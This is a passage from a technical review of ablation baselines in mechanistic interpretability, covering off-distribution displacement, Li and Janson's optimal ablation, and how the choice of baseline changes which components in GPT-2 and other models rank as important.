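The patch adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation. This turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5, the other two output zero, and the network assigns the input to class A. The patch worked by switching on the third unit, which no real input activates, although the result makes it look as if the patch found the direction that separates the classes. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The patch also changes the answer to A for the other class B activation, but through a unit that a real class A input also uses.

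Replacing the whole input to these units with the mean of real activations could not have caused this. A ReLU receives a weighted sum plus a constant, so for the mean activation it receives the average of the values it receives for the real ones. If none of those values is positive, their average isn't either, and the unit still outputs zero.

This protection disappears when a researcher averages one component and leaves the others alone. Suppose components a and b always output the same number, either 4 or 6, and a later unit computes max(0, b − a). The unit outputs 0 on every real input. If mean ablation sets a to 5, the unit outputs 1 whenever b is 6. Resample ablation activates the unit less often but more strongly. A quarter of the time, it pairs a = 4 with b = 6, and the unit outputs 2.

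An unusual activation can also leave the output unchanged in one test and alter it in another. Grant and colleagues extended their network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favors it. With the patched activation, the network still outputs A when the signal is weak, but switches to C once the signal passes 0.75. On real inputs, the network never outputs C when the signal is below 1.

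Some displacements don't affect the model's output. If later layers multiply the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a direction that W maps to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so an ablation can move h any distance along v without changing the result. Similarly, if a later step uses only the sign of a number, replacing 9 with 2 doesn't change the output, even though it may create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal operation.

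According to Grant and colleagues, whether a displacement is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. A displacement may alter intermediate activations but leave the final output unchanged. That would not affect a claim about the model's answer, but it could invalidate a claim about how an intermediate layer works.

They also measured displacement in language models from the Llama family, for three kinds of intervention:

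- Mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two average activations.
- Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features.
- Distributed alignment search, which swaps a learned part of the activation space between inputs.

In each case they compared changed activations with natural ones by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. All three interventions produced larger distances than they found between two sets of natural activations, even though such methods often change behaviour in the intended way. They did not measure zero, mean, resample or optimal ablation, so their results don't show how much those baselines diverge. They also stress that divergence alone does not invalidate a method, and propose a training loss that reduces it.

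### How researchers check for displacement

Some researchers now report how far their interventions move the model's activations. One common check uses the norm ratio, which is the length of the changed activation divided by the length of the original, and the cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match and equals 1 when they are the same.

Kumaran and colleagues used both on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model to rate its confidence in its own answers and found evidence that it stores an estimate at the line break just after the answer. In one experiment, they replaced the whole residual stream at that position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which partly disrupted the confidence ratings. The same replacement one token later had no effect.

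At layer 25, where the effect was largest, the averaged activation had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the original and a norm ratio of 0.995. Among pairs of natural activations from different trials, the middle 90 percent had cosine similarities between 0.998 and 1.000 and norm ratios between 0.90 and 1.10. Mean ablation was well inside both ranges.

Mean ablation should nearly always pass this comparison, because it moves the activation less on average than the difference between two natural activations, which is exactly the displacement that resample ablation would cause. The cosine similarities are also so high for all pairs that they barely distinguish one trial from another. When Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, the model's ratings shifted in the direction of the inserted activation, so differences within the natural range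 are evidently large enough to affect its output.

The neighboring token provides better evidence, because mean ablation moved the activation by a similar amount there without changing the ratings. The effect at the line break is therefore unlikely to be a generic reaction to displacement. The researchers conclude that all their interventions stayed within natural variation. Their figures support this for mean ablation, but not for their strongest main steering test, which added a confidence direction to the stream. In that test, cosine similarity fell to between 0.992 and 0.995, below the natural range.

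**Distance in standard deviations.** A plain distance treats all directions alike, although activations may vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

√[ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ]

Here a is the inserted activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activation's numbers vary and how they vary together. If the activation is a single number, the formula gives its distance from the mean in standard deviations.

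*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers during training), applies this check to patched activations. It fits μ and Σ to clean data and flags patches that land far from that data. It labels a distant patch harmless if it barely changes the score and pernicious if it changes the score a lot. This is a reasonable warning system, but the labels are only guesses. A distant patch can have a large effect because it removed something the model needs, and a patch that has little effect on one set of inputs may have a large effect on another.

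The Mahalanobis distance also has a blind spot for mean ablation. The distance from the mean to itself is zero, so an average over the clean data passes perfectly, however rarely the component produces anything like it. For the component that outputs 4 or 6, with a present value of 4, the checks give:

| Value inserted | Norm ratio | Mahalanobis distance | Produced on real inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
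| 0 (zero) | 0 | 5 | No |
| 5 (mean) | 1.25 | 0 | No |
| 6 (resampled) | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |

By both measures, the mean looks more normal than the value that really occurs. A density estimate, one of several extra measures that Grant and colleagues use, can catch this problem. It places a small bell curve on each observed activation and adds up the curves. If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.25, the estimated density at 5 is about 1/1,500 of the density at 4. If the standard deviation is 1, the curves overlap so much that 5 looks slightly more typical than 4. The result depends on the standard deviation the researcher chooses, and density is much harder to estimate when activations have hundreds of dimensions.

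### Comparing baselines in the same model

Two studies from late 2026 compare several baselines within one model, though neither includes a trained constant. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested an image classifier on 50,000 images. They ablated 12 of its layers one at a time: six attention layers and six Mamba layers, which carry information between positions by a mechanism other than attention.

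Resample ablation did significantly more damage than mean ablation for seven of the 12 components and significantly less for none. On average it lowered accuracy by a further 0.18 percentage points. The two methods ranked the components in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Kousar and Zia attribute the extra damage to resample ablation's larger displacement, which they put at about √2 times that of mean ablation. This matches the formulas, which give a squared distance of 2V for resample ablation and V for mean ablation. The factor is only approximate in their experiment because they used one mean for all image positions, which fits each position less well than its own mean would.

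A control tested how much of the damage came from displacement alone. For each component, the displacement caused by mean ablation had its entries shuffled, which kept its length but scrambled its direction. In the smallest of the three model sizes tested, real and shuffled displacements did nearly equal damage. The 90 percent interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points, compared with an average accuracy loss of 0.34 points from mean ablation. A mean ablation score in this model may therefore reflect how sensitive a location is more than what the component computes there.

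That result doesn't hold everywhere. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, an image model that uses only attention, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the shuffled displacement lowered it by 10.1. The two displacements had the same length, so the sevenfold difference came from their direction. Shuffling can create unusual activations, because it may put large values where the model normally has small ones. The effect of a displacement also depends on where it is applied. In MambaVision, displacements of about 0.19 times the size of the residual stream lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention layer and 0.08 at one Mamba layer.

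Kousar and Zia also measured the downstream effects of ablating all six attention layers together. Accuracy fell by 20.6 points, and the residual stream after the last tested layer moved by 0.47 relative to its normal size. Shuffled displacements of the same size, aligned with one another as the real ones were, moved it by only 0.29. The inserted values were equally far from normal in both cases, but the later layers amplified the real ablation more.

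In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) placed zero, mean and resample ablation on a single scale. They studied individual MLP neurons in four language models as the models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

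For a statement x with partner x′, let m be the midpoint between the neuron's two activations. The *dose* of an inserted value v is

λ = 2(m − v) / [ A(x′) − A(x) ]

The dose is +1 at the neuron's own activation, −1 at its activation on the partner, and 0 at the midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues treat the range from −1 to +1 as natural.

Suppose the neuron outputs 4 on true statements and 6 on false ones. Replacing its output with the mean, 5, gives a dose of 0 and removes the signal. Zero is on the same side of the mean as 4 but five times as far away, so replacing the output with zero gives a dose of +5 on true statements and −5 on false ones. This exaggerates the correct signal on true statements and reverses it on false ones, which would push the model towards the verdict "true" on every statement.

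The mean is less neutral than it looks here because real statements vary. If one pair gives activations of 5.8 and 6.2, the midpoint is 6 and the difference is only 0.4, so inserting the overall mean of 5 gives a dose of 5 in size. In the researchers' data, doses from mean ablation averaged about zero but reached 5.1. Resample ablation gives a dose near +1 when the other statement has the same truth value and near −1 when it has the opposite value. The variance of its doses ranged from 1.35 to 2.48 across the neurons.

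A neuron can produce the inserted value on other prompts even when the dose is outside the natural range. In the example with 5.8 and 6.2, 5 is unusual for this pair but could be an ordinary activation for other statements. The scale therefore mostly measures how badly a value fits the prompt the model is processing.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how neurons and other small units in later layers responded to different doses. Within the natural range, most of these units' contributions to the verdict changed almost linearly with the dose, but the response leveled off past −1. The effect of a small dose therefore can't be reliably estimated from the effect of a very large one. Under zero or mean ablation, the researcher doesn't choose the dose, and it differs from one statement to the next.

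## How does optimal ablation choose its constant, and what does that constant measure?

Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose the inserted value without considering how it affects the model's output. Li and Janson's optimal ablation instead uses the constant that least harms the model's performance. They derive the method from a question about the component's importance: what is the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without it?

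In that question, "performance on a task" means the average mismatch with the intact model's predictions, as in the ablation loss gap. "The model could have achieved" means that the researcher changes only the component's output, without changing any weights. "Without the component" means that the inserted value must be statistically independent of the prompt, so the ablation has to be total.

Optimal ablation differs from the other methods because it uses the best constant, meaning the one that does the least damage. Suppose two replacements both remove everything the component computed about the prompt, but one does more damage than the other. Li and Janson argue that the extra damage can't come from losing the component, since the other replacement removed it too. The fair measure is therefore the smallest gap that any total ablation can achieve.

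For a fixed constant a, write g(a) for the average loss over prompts X from the task:

g(a) = average over X of L( M(X, a), M(X) )

The optimal constant a* is the value of a that makes g(a) smallest, and g(a*) is the component's importance on that task.

### Deletion and spoofing

The argument depends on separating two sources of damage. One, *deletion*, is the loss of information that the component computed from the prompt and that later components use. Later components lose this result but still have access to the words of the prompt, which remain in the residual stream.

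*Spoofing* is damage from information that the replacement introduces. This information can make the model treat the prompt like a different one. For example, replacing a name mover head's activation with one from a "Tom" prompt can lead the model to favor "Tom". The information can also contradict information from the other components, so that the model processes the prompt in a way it never processed any training input.

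Spoofing can occur without an off-distribution state, because an activation from another prompt can give the model wrong information about the current one even if real inputs produce the resulting state.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and distinguishes them using only one component. It gives the first label a probability of 1 on x and the second label a probability of 1 on x′. Without the component's information, a reasonable prediction would be 0.5 for each label. The KL divergence from the original output would then be 1 × log(1/0.5) = log 2, or about 0.69. But if the component's activation on x is replaced with its activation on x′, the model gives the right label a probability of 0, and the divergence is infinite.

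A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the loss in a language model would be finite, but it would still be much larger for a swapped activation than for an even guess. If the classifier is 99 percent sure of its answers, an even guess gives a loss of 0.64 and a swapped activation gives 4.50. Resample ablation draws the wrong input half the time, so its average loss is 2.25, about three and a half times the loss from guessing evenly with no information.

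Every total ablation deletes everything the component computed about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any difference between the optimal ablation gap and another total ablation's gap to spoofing. They expect the best constant to fit as well as possible with the information from the other components, either because it conveys that no information is available or because it is a compromise between many possible prompts. By this accounting, spoofing makes up most of what the older methods measure. On the IOI task, the optimal gap was about a third of the mean-ablation gap for the median component of GPT-2 small.

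### Why no total ablation does less damage

To prove this, let A be the value that a total ablation inserts. A is always 0 for zero ablation, always μ for mean ablation, and random for resample ablation.

1. Consider only the runs in which A takes one particular value a. Since A is independent of X, these runs contain the same mix of prompts as the whole task, so their average loss is g(a).
2. The ablation's overall loss gap is the average of g(a) over the values that A takes, or E[g(A)].
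3. By definition, g(a*) is no larger than g(a) for any a. An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) is itself at least g(a*), so g(a*) ≤ E[g(A)].

Randomness therefore never helps, because always using one particular value from those that resample ablation draws would do at least as well as drawing them at random.

The first step fails for partial ablations. If A can depend on X, the prompts that receive a given value a may be unrepresentative, so their average loss need not be g(a). In the extreme case, the inserted value is the component's own activation and the gap is zero. Counterfactual ablation can therefore do less damage than the optimal constant without contradicting the theorem, because it may preserve some of the original information. On IOI, it typically did more damage. Li and Janson take this as evidence that most of the damage from counterfactual ablation is spoofing,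 since it does more damage despite removing less information.

The guarantee also holds only for the loss and the task that define g. A constant that minimizes the KL divergence might not minimize the fall in logit difference, and on a different task it may hurt performance more than the mean does.

### When the best constant is the mean

Optimal and mean ablation coincide in one simple case. Suppose the rest of the model is linear in the component's activation, so that M(X, a) = Wa + b(X), where W is a fixed matrix and b(X) collects everything that doesn't pass through the component. Suppose also that the loss is squared distance. The term b(X) cancels when we subtract the intact output from the ablated one:

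M(X, a) − M(X) = W(a − A(X)) = W(a − μ) − W d(X)

The next step is to square the length and average over prompts. The deviation d(X) averages to zero, so the cross term disappears:

g(a) = ‖W(a − μ)‖² + average of ‖W d(X)‖²

Only the first term depends on a, and it is zero when a = μ, so the mean is an optimal constant. Li and Janson state a more general version in which W can vary between prompts, as long as it is independent of the component's activation. They present optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear models.

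Real transformers break these conditions. Attention patterns, LayerNorm, MLP neurons and the final softmax are all nonlinear, and the usual loss is the KL divergence. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, a study of how to shrink networks by replacing some of their units with constants, derived a formula that shows where the best constant goes instead. For a unit that outputs a single number, let aᵢ be its activation on prompt i. Let rᵢ be the slope of the loss at that activation and hᵢ its curvature, which measures how quickly the loss grows as the activation moves away. To a second-order approximation, the best constant is

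( Σ hᵢ aᵢ ) / ( Σ hᵢ ) − ( Σ rᵢ ) / ( Σ hᵢ )

as long as the curvatures add up to a positive number. The first part is an average that gives more weight to prompts on which the model is sensitive to the unit. The second shifts the constant in whichever direction lowers the loss. The formula reduces to the plain mean if all the slopes are zero and all the curvatures are equal.

Asiaee measures the loss against correct answers, so the slopes can differ from zero. Li and Janson's loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, so the slopes are zero because the loss is at its minimum when every component keeps its own activation. To this order of approximation, the optimal constant differs from the mean only because the model is more sensitive to changes in the activation on some prompts than on others.

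For the component that outputs 4 or 6 equally often, suppose the curvature is 1 when it outputs 4 and 9 when it outputs 6. The curvature-weighted average is (1 × 4 + 9 × 6)/10 = 5.8. The approximate loss, which averages half the curvature times the squared displacement, is 2.5 at the mean of 5 and 0.9 at 5.8. The loss is lower at 5.8 because the larger displacement falls on the prompts where the curvature is low.

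The formula is reliable only when the constant is close to the real activations. If the next step computes (a − 5)², as in the earlier example, the curvatures at 4 and 6 are equal, so the formula gives 5. But 5 is the worst value between 4 and 6, and either endpoint would do no damage.

### Finding the constant

No exact formula exists for a real model, so Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent. They start at the component's mean activation on the task. They run a small batch of prompts through both the intact and ablated models, compute the mismatch, and move the constant slightly in the direction that reduces it. The model's weights stay frozen. Repeating this over many batches gives an estimate of a*.

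The theorem concerns the true optimum, which gradient descent may not reach. In the (a − 5)² example, the loss is flat at exactly 5, so a search that started there would not move. In practice, a mean estimated from samples would differ slightly from 5, so the search would move to 4 or 6. But in a large network, gradient descent can settle at a local minimum that is not the true optimum, so a measured gap may be larger than the true minimum.

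For single components, Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant for all later positions. Few prompts reach the last positions, so a separate constant there could reveal which prompt the model was reading. They left the activation of the padding token at the start of every prompt unchanged, because it is the same on every input.

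For circuits, they used one constant per component at all other positions. They started it at the average over positions after the ninth, because activations at the earliest positions can be unusual. A single constant also works on prompts whose words don't line up. Adding "not" after "is" in "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word by one place, so a position-by-position replacement from the second prompt would insert the activation for "a" at the position of "city" in the first.

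A head in GPT-2 small builds its output from only 64 numbers, so its outputs lie in a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Li and Janson train these 64 numbers rather than all 768 numbers of the output. If all 768 were trained freely, the constant could include directions that the head can never write to, and would act as a general correction to the model. With one constant per component, GPT-2 small needs 144 × 64 numbers for the heads and 12 × 768 for the MLP blocks, or 18,432 in total. Separate constants for each position multiply this total.

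In a circuit search, the best constants depend on which parts of the model remain, so Li and Janson train the constants during the search. Some edges then carry a blend of the real activation and the constant. Li and Janson update the constant only through edges that carry the constant alone, since the best value to mix with a real activation may be a poor value on its own.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates transformers into readable programs, reuses this joint training with the same learning rate of 0.002 for the constants. It also trains constants to replace LayerNorm's changing scale factor.

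Li and Janson ran all their experiments on a single GPU, and a circuit search took one to two hours. Larger models require more compute. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found optimal ablation intractable on larger models.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Optimal ablation can also replace noise in experiments that trace factual recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* adds noise to the embeddings of the words that name a subject, then restores clean activations. Li and Janson instead replace those embeddings with a trained constant and restore activations in the same way. They picture the constant as a generic subject, so the model would process something like "some country" rather than a distorted "France".

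They score a component by the share of the lost probability that it restores:

1 − [ average of max(0, p<sub>intact</sub> − p<sub>restored</sub>) ] / [ average p<sub>intact</sub> − average p<sub>corrupted</sub> ]

The three p terms are the probabilities of the correct answer in the intact model, after the component's clean activation is restored, and with the subject removed. Negative scores count as zero. Li and Janson train the constant to make the numerator as small as possible, so it is the generic subject for which restoring the component is most effective.

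The experiment used prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, with 60 percent for training the constants and the rest for comparing the methods. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6 percent in the intact model, 12.3 percent with noise and 8.7 percent with the trained constant. One likely reason the constant lowered the probability further is that a noised embedding still contains the original, whereas a constant contains no information about which subject it replaced.

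The constants also distinguished important layers from unimportant ones more clearly than noise did. When Li and Janson restored five neighboring attention layers at the last token, the highest score was 42.6 percent with constants, for layers 30 to 34, and 20.2 percent with noise. For windows centered on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average score was 1.7 percent with constants and 7.0 percent with noise. Restored individually with constants, attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each scored above 8 percent. Under noise, single layers had shown such small effects that the original researchers concentrated on groups of layers.

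The training rewards high scores, but the low scores in the middle layers and the use of separate test prompts are evidence that it doesn't simply inflate them. Still, the contrast between high and low scores can't show that the sharper map is more accurate, because no one knows independently where GPT-2 XL stores these facts.

The two methods also give different estimates of how much the subject's last token matters. The original study identified the MLP blocks at that token as an early site of recall. With noise, restoring a window of five MLP layers at that token alone gave a peak score of 19.3 percent, more than half of the 33.8 percent from restoring them at all the subject's tokens. With trained constants, the figures were 11.1 and 35.2 percent, so the subject's earlier tokens appear to matter more than the noise experiments suggested. Li and Janson leave open whether better localization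 would help with practical tasks such as editing what a model knows.

### Reading predictions from the middle of a model

Researchers also want to know what a model would predict if it stopped computing partway through. The simplest method applies the model's final output step to the last token's residual stream after some layer, which is equivalent to zero-ablating every later layer. This method can fail because middle layers may represent information differently from the final ones. The tuned lens improves on it by training a linear map that translates the middle layer's activation into the form the final layer would have produced.

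Li and Janson propose the *optimal constant attention lens*. After a chosen layer, it replaces the output of every attention layer at the last token with a trained constant and lets the MLP blocks run as usual. The last token can't receive information from earlier tokens after that layer, so the prediction must come from the information it already holds. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. The lens therefore trains at most 76,800 numbers for each starting layer, compared with about 2.6 million for the tuned lens.

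The lens predicted GPT-2 XL's final output more accurately than the tuned lens. Its loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level the tuned lens didn't reach even at the last layer. Li and Janson also altered the middle layer's activation in several ways and compared the change in each lens's prediction with the change in the model's real output. The two changes matched more closely for their lens, in both size and direction, at every layer.

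Li and Janson also tested their lens on text classification. Models sometimes compute a correct answer in a middle layer but then output a wrong one, especially when the prompt contains wrongly answered examples that later layers seem to imitate. For each lens, they calculated the gain in accuracy from reading the answer at the lens's most accurate layer instead of using the model's final answer. Their lens gave a larger gain than the tuned lens on 12 of 15 datasets when the examples in the prompt were correct, and on 11 of 15 when they were false. The largest reported improvements were in sorting Wikipedia articles by topic, where the gain rose from 2.9 percentage points with the tuned lens to 18.0 with theirs when the examples were correct, and from 19.2 to 28.8 when they were false.

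These results support the lens more than they support optimal constants themselves. The two lenses differ in what they train, but one also keeps the model's own MLP blocks, while the other replaces everything with a linear map. Some of the advantage probably comes from keeping the MLP blocks.

### Is the optimal constant the canonical measure?

Li and Janson call optimal ablation "in a certain sense" a canonical way to measure importance, because it gives the only answer to their guiding question. Their proof supports this claim if we accept the question. But they acknowledge that they have no entirely precise definition of importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure is the right one. The dispute is therefore about whether the question captures what researchers want to know.

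"Could have achieved" could also refer to a model trained from the start without the component, which might have learned to do the job some other way. Li and Janson rule out this reading by holding the weights fixed, since they want to explain the model at hand. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), a study of networks that label each element of a sequence, found that the two approaches, removing a component after training and retraining without it, gave answers that differed by roughly a factor of ten in some designs. In those designs, removing the component also cut a path that other information used.

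If a component produces the same activation on every prompt in a task, replacing it with that constant leaves the model's output unchanged. The optimal gap is then zero, however heavily later components depend on the activation. The imaginary head that only signals a repeated name would score zero on IOI, where a name always repeats, even though replacing its activation with an average over ABC prompts makes it look vital. Optimal ablation therefore measures how much the model relies on differences between prompts within the task. It captures what sets the task apart from other text only if the researcher widens the task to include other text.

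The gap also depends on the mix of prompts, even when the component does the same job. Suppose the two-input classifier is fully certain of its answers before ablation, and the constant can produce any split of probability between the two labels. The best constant then gives each label a probability equal to its share of the prompts. The gap is 0.69 when the inputs are equally common and 0.33 when one of them makes up 90 percent of the prompts.

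Optimal ablation trains its constants to minimize the same loss that it then uses to measure importance. With thousands of trained numbers, the constants might tune the model to the task, as fine-tuning would, as well as replace the missing parts. Li and Janson reply that optimal ablation only removes computation, because a constant can't transform anything. Asiaee gives an exact version of this point for a unit whose output goes into a linear step. Holding the unit at c is the same as deleting it and adding c times its outgoing weights to the next layer's bias, which leaves a smaller network with a different bias. The new bias can still change which later neurons are active, so the reply doesn't fully answer the concern about tuning.

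Li and Janson therefore tested random circuits. If the constants alone could produce the behaviour, a random set of edges should work about as well as a carefully chosen one. On IOI, random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average KL divergence of 2.72 from the full model, compared with 0.18 for a circuit of similar size found by their search. On a task in which the model completes a date with a later year, the figures were 0.90 and 0.03. They trained the constants for only 200 batches in this test instead of the usual 10,000, but smaller trials suggested that more training would not help the random circuits much.

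This makes it very unlikely that the constants create the behaviour from nothing, but it is weaker evidence against subtler tuning. Similar random circuits scored 4.53 with means in place of trained constants, so training removed about 40 percent of the divergence even where there was no sensible circuit to find. Li and Janson's account would explain that reduction as less spoofing, but the check can't distinguish this from tuning. It is also a poor test of whether a well-chosen constant could make a nearly complete mechanism work, because a random set of edges is unlikely to contain one.

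**Unused mechanisms.** A model may contain several mechanisms that can produce the same answer, and a trained constant may activate one that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson list this as a limitation, but think it unlikely for complex tasks because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

Evidence of redundancy in trained networks weakens this reply. Michel and colleagues could remove almost any single encoder head from their translation model without a significant effect. Ahmad and colleagues describe self-repair, in which later components adjust after an ablation, so the behaviour partly survives and the ablated component looks less important than it was. Self-repair can affect any ablation method, but optimal ablation may make the problem worse. It selects the constant that keeps performance highest, which could be the one for which the rest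 of the model compensates most.

Optimal ablation can't avoid spoofing when every possible constant conveys something definite. Suppose the component in the two-input classifier outputs −1 on x and +1 on x′, and the next step looks only at the sign. Any constant then makes the model act as if the input were x or as if it were x′, and none can express doubt. If the classifier is 99 percent sure of its answers, the smallest achievable gap is 2.25, the same as for resample ablation, whereas an even guess would give a gap of 0.64. Li and Janson accept that optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing, and say the likely problem cases are components that normally convey strong, exact information.

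They suggest that an extension could detect such components by training several constants and using whichever works best on each prompt. If two constants bring the loss close to zero, the component behaves like a two-way switch. The extended method is no longer a total ablation, because the choice of constant depends on the prompt.

Later work raises doubts about replacing a component with any constant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which tests its own circuits with mean ablation, repeats Redwood Research's objections to that method, including its unpredictable effect on performance and the loss of variation that the model may depend on. Training the constant partly answers the first objection, because it minimizes the average damage, but it doesn't address the lost variation. In the study's early results, the test was much harder for a circuit to pass when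 the components outside it took values sampled from pretraining data than when they took their means, though the researchers consider the loss of rigor from using means tolerable.

A low loss also doesn't prove that a circuit is the one the model uses. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same search method and found pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts. In one set of these pairs, with zeros as the baseline, choosing the circuit with the better score lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That figure doesn't apply to trained constants, but optimal ablation also scores circuits by how closely their output matches the model's.

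*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested trained constants more directly. It measured whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. One IOI circuit agreed with the model on 98.7 percent of the prompts the model got right, but only 9.3 percent of those it got wrong. If misleading replacement values caused such failures, constants trained to do the least damage should largely fix them. Replacing the rest of the model with trained constants improved agreement on both kinds of prompt for some circuits on Docstring, a task about completing code documentation, but large gaps remained on IOI.

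## Does the baseline change which components look important?

The choice of baseline can change the size of the ablation loss gaps used to measure importance, and it can also change their order. If one baseline tripled every gap, researchers would still agree about which components matter most. A change in order has larger consequences, because researchers usually investigate only the highest-ranked components.

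Ablating the same few heads with two baselines shows whether the baseline changes the amount of damage, but not whether it changes which heads rank as most important. Testing that requires repeating the whole ranking with the second baseline, which several of the studies below did not do.

### 156 components on one task

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks one at a time on the IOI task, using each of six baselines. They measured the effect of each ablation by KL divergence and computed the averages for mean ablation over 20,000 prompts. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods rank the components in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

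| Baseline | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, replacing its activation with zeros did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. Using its activation from another prompt did nearly six times as much damage as the best constant, and using its mean activation did three times as much.

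For the median component, the optimal gap was 89 percent of the counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap was only 12 percent of the average counterfactual gap. A minority of components must therefore have counterfactual gaps many times larger than their optimal gaps. Spoofing could explain this, but so could components that signal a repeated name, because replacing their output with a constant can preserve that signal, while replacing it with an activation from an ABC prompt removes it.

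Changing the baseline changes some components' gaps by a larger factor than others, so it can also change how the components rank. Compared with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, the ranking from zero ablation was the least similar and the ranking from optimal ablation was the most similar. The logarithms of the gaps followed the same pattern, with correlations to counterfactual ablation of 0.626 for zero ablation and 0.908 for optimal ablation.

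A rank correlation gives all 156 components equal weight, including the many that hardly affect the task. A value of 0.590 could mean that zero ablation puts different heads at the top of the ranking, or that it mostly reorders heads near the bottom. The correlations also come from one artificial task in one small model.

### Counterfactual ablation as a yardstick

These correlations measure accuracy only if counterfactual ablation ranks the components roughly correctly. Li and Janson chose it because they think it may be the best of the older measures of lost information. Nobody can check its ranking directly, because there is no independent list of how important each component is.

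Counterfactual ablation is a questionable standard of comparison. A component that encodes the place, the object or the sentence structure keeps much of its output under this method, so it will look unimportant even if the model needs it. The method also causes some spoofing. Even a perfect measure of lost information would therefore not correlate perfectly with counterfactual ablation.

Prompt length may also have put resample ablation at a disadvantage. IOI prompts vary in length, so Li and Janson cut the prompt supplying the replacement activations if it was too long and padded it at the start if it was too short. After a cut, the last token of the current prompt receives an activation from the middle of another sentence. Counterfactual prompts usually line up token by token, so this misalignment may explain some of the disagreement between the two methods.

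### Why zeros change the order most

The displacement formulas explain part of the pattern. Suppose the loss grows in proportion to the squared displacement, at the same rate for every component. The gap is then proportional to V for mean ablation, 2V for resample ablation and V + ‖μ‖² for zero ablation. Mean and resample ablation therefore rank components in the same order. Zero ablation can rank them differently, because ‖μ‖² can be large for one component and negligible for another.

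With invented numbers for three components:

| Component | V | ‖μ‖² | Mean gap | Resample gap | Zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

A ranks first under every baseline because it scores far higher than the others. B and C have similar scores, and zero ablation reverses their order because C has a large average output.

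Real networks follow the formulas only loosely. Kousar and Zia's image classifier fits them well, since mean and resample ablation ranked its components in almost the same order. On IOI, mean and resample ablation agree equally well with counterfactual ablation, and zero ablation gives different results, as the formulas suggest. But the average resample gap was only 1.4 times the average mean gap, while the formulas predict a ratio of 2.

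If the formulas are roughly right, zero and mean ablation should give similar results in any model whose average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers evidence from seven language models. For each of many grammatical rules, the researchers used 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to select the top 1 percent of the model's units. They then ablated those units and measured accuracy on another 500 pairs.

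In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the accuracy drops from zero ablation and mean ablation had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the first five models, the average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, so the two methods inserted almost the same value. GPT-2's averages often differ significantly from zero.

Agreement between zeros and means in those five models is therefore weak evidence that a result would hold under other baselines, such as resampling, which would insert quite different values. Most comparisons of baselines also use GPT-2, which may be unusual. In newer models, the choice between zeros and means may matter less than Li and Janson's figures suggest. The grammar study doesn't show whether this is true of rankings, because it ablated the same units with zeros and with means and compared only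 the damage.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when damaging a model's weights instead of its activations. Replacing the damaged weights with the mean of the whole matrix, which is very small, gave a median KL divergence within about 2 percent of that from setting them to zero. Using column means instead changed the median by a factor of about 1.5, though conditions that did more damage with zeros still tended to do more damage with column means.

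### Dominant heads in a larger model

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that a model needs for a particular skill. Testing each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads individually is slow, so they ran the model 100 times on mathematics problems, each time zeroing a random 2 percent of the heads. They then used regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the changes in the score, and kept the top five.

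They ablated these five heads with zeros and again with means. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and the general score averages four tests of language and knowledge. The changes are in percentage points:

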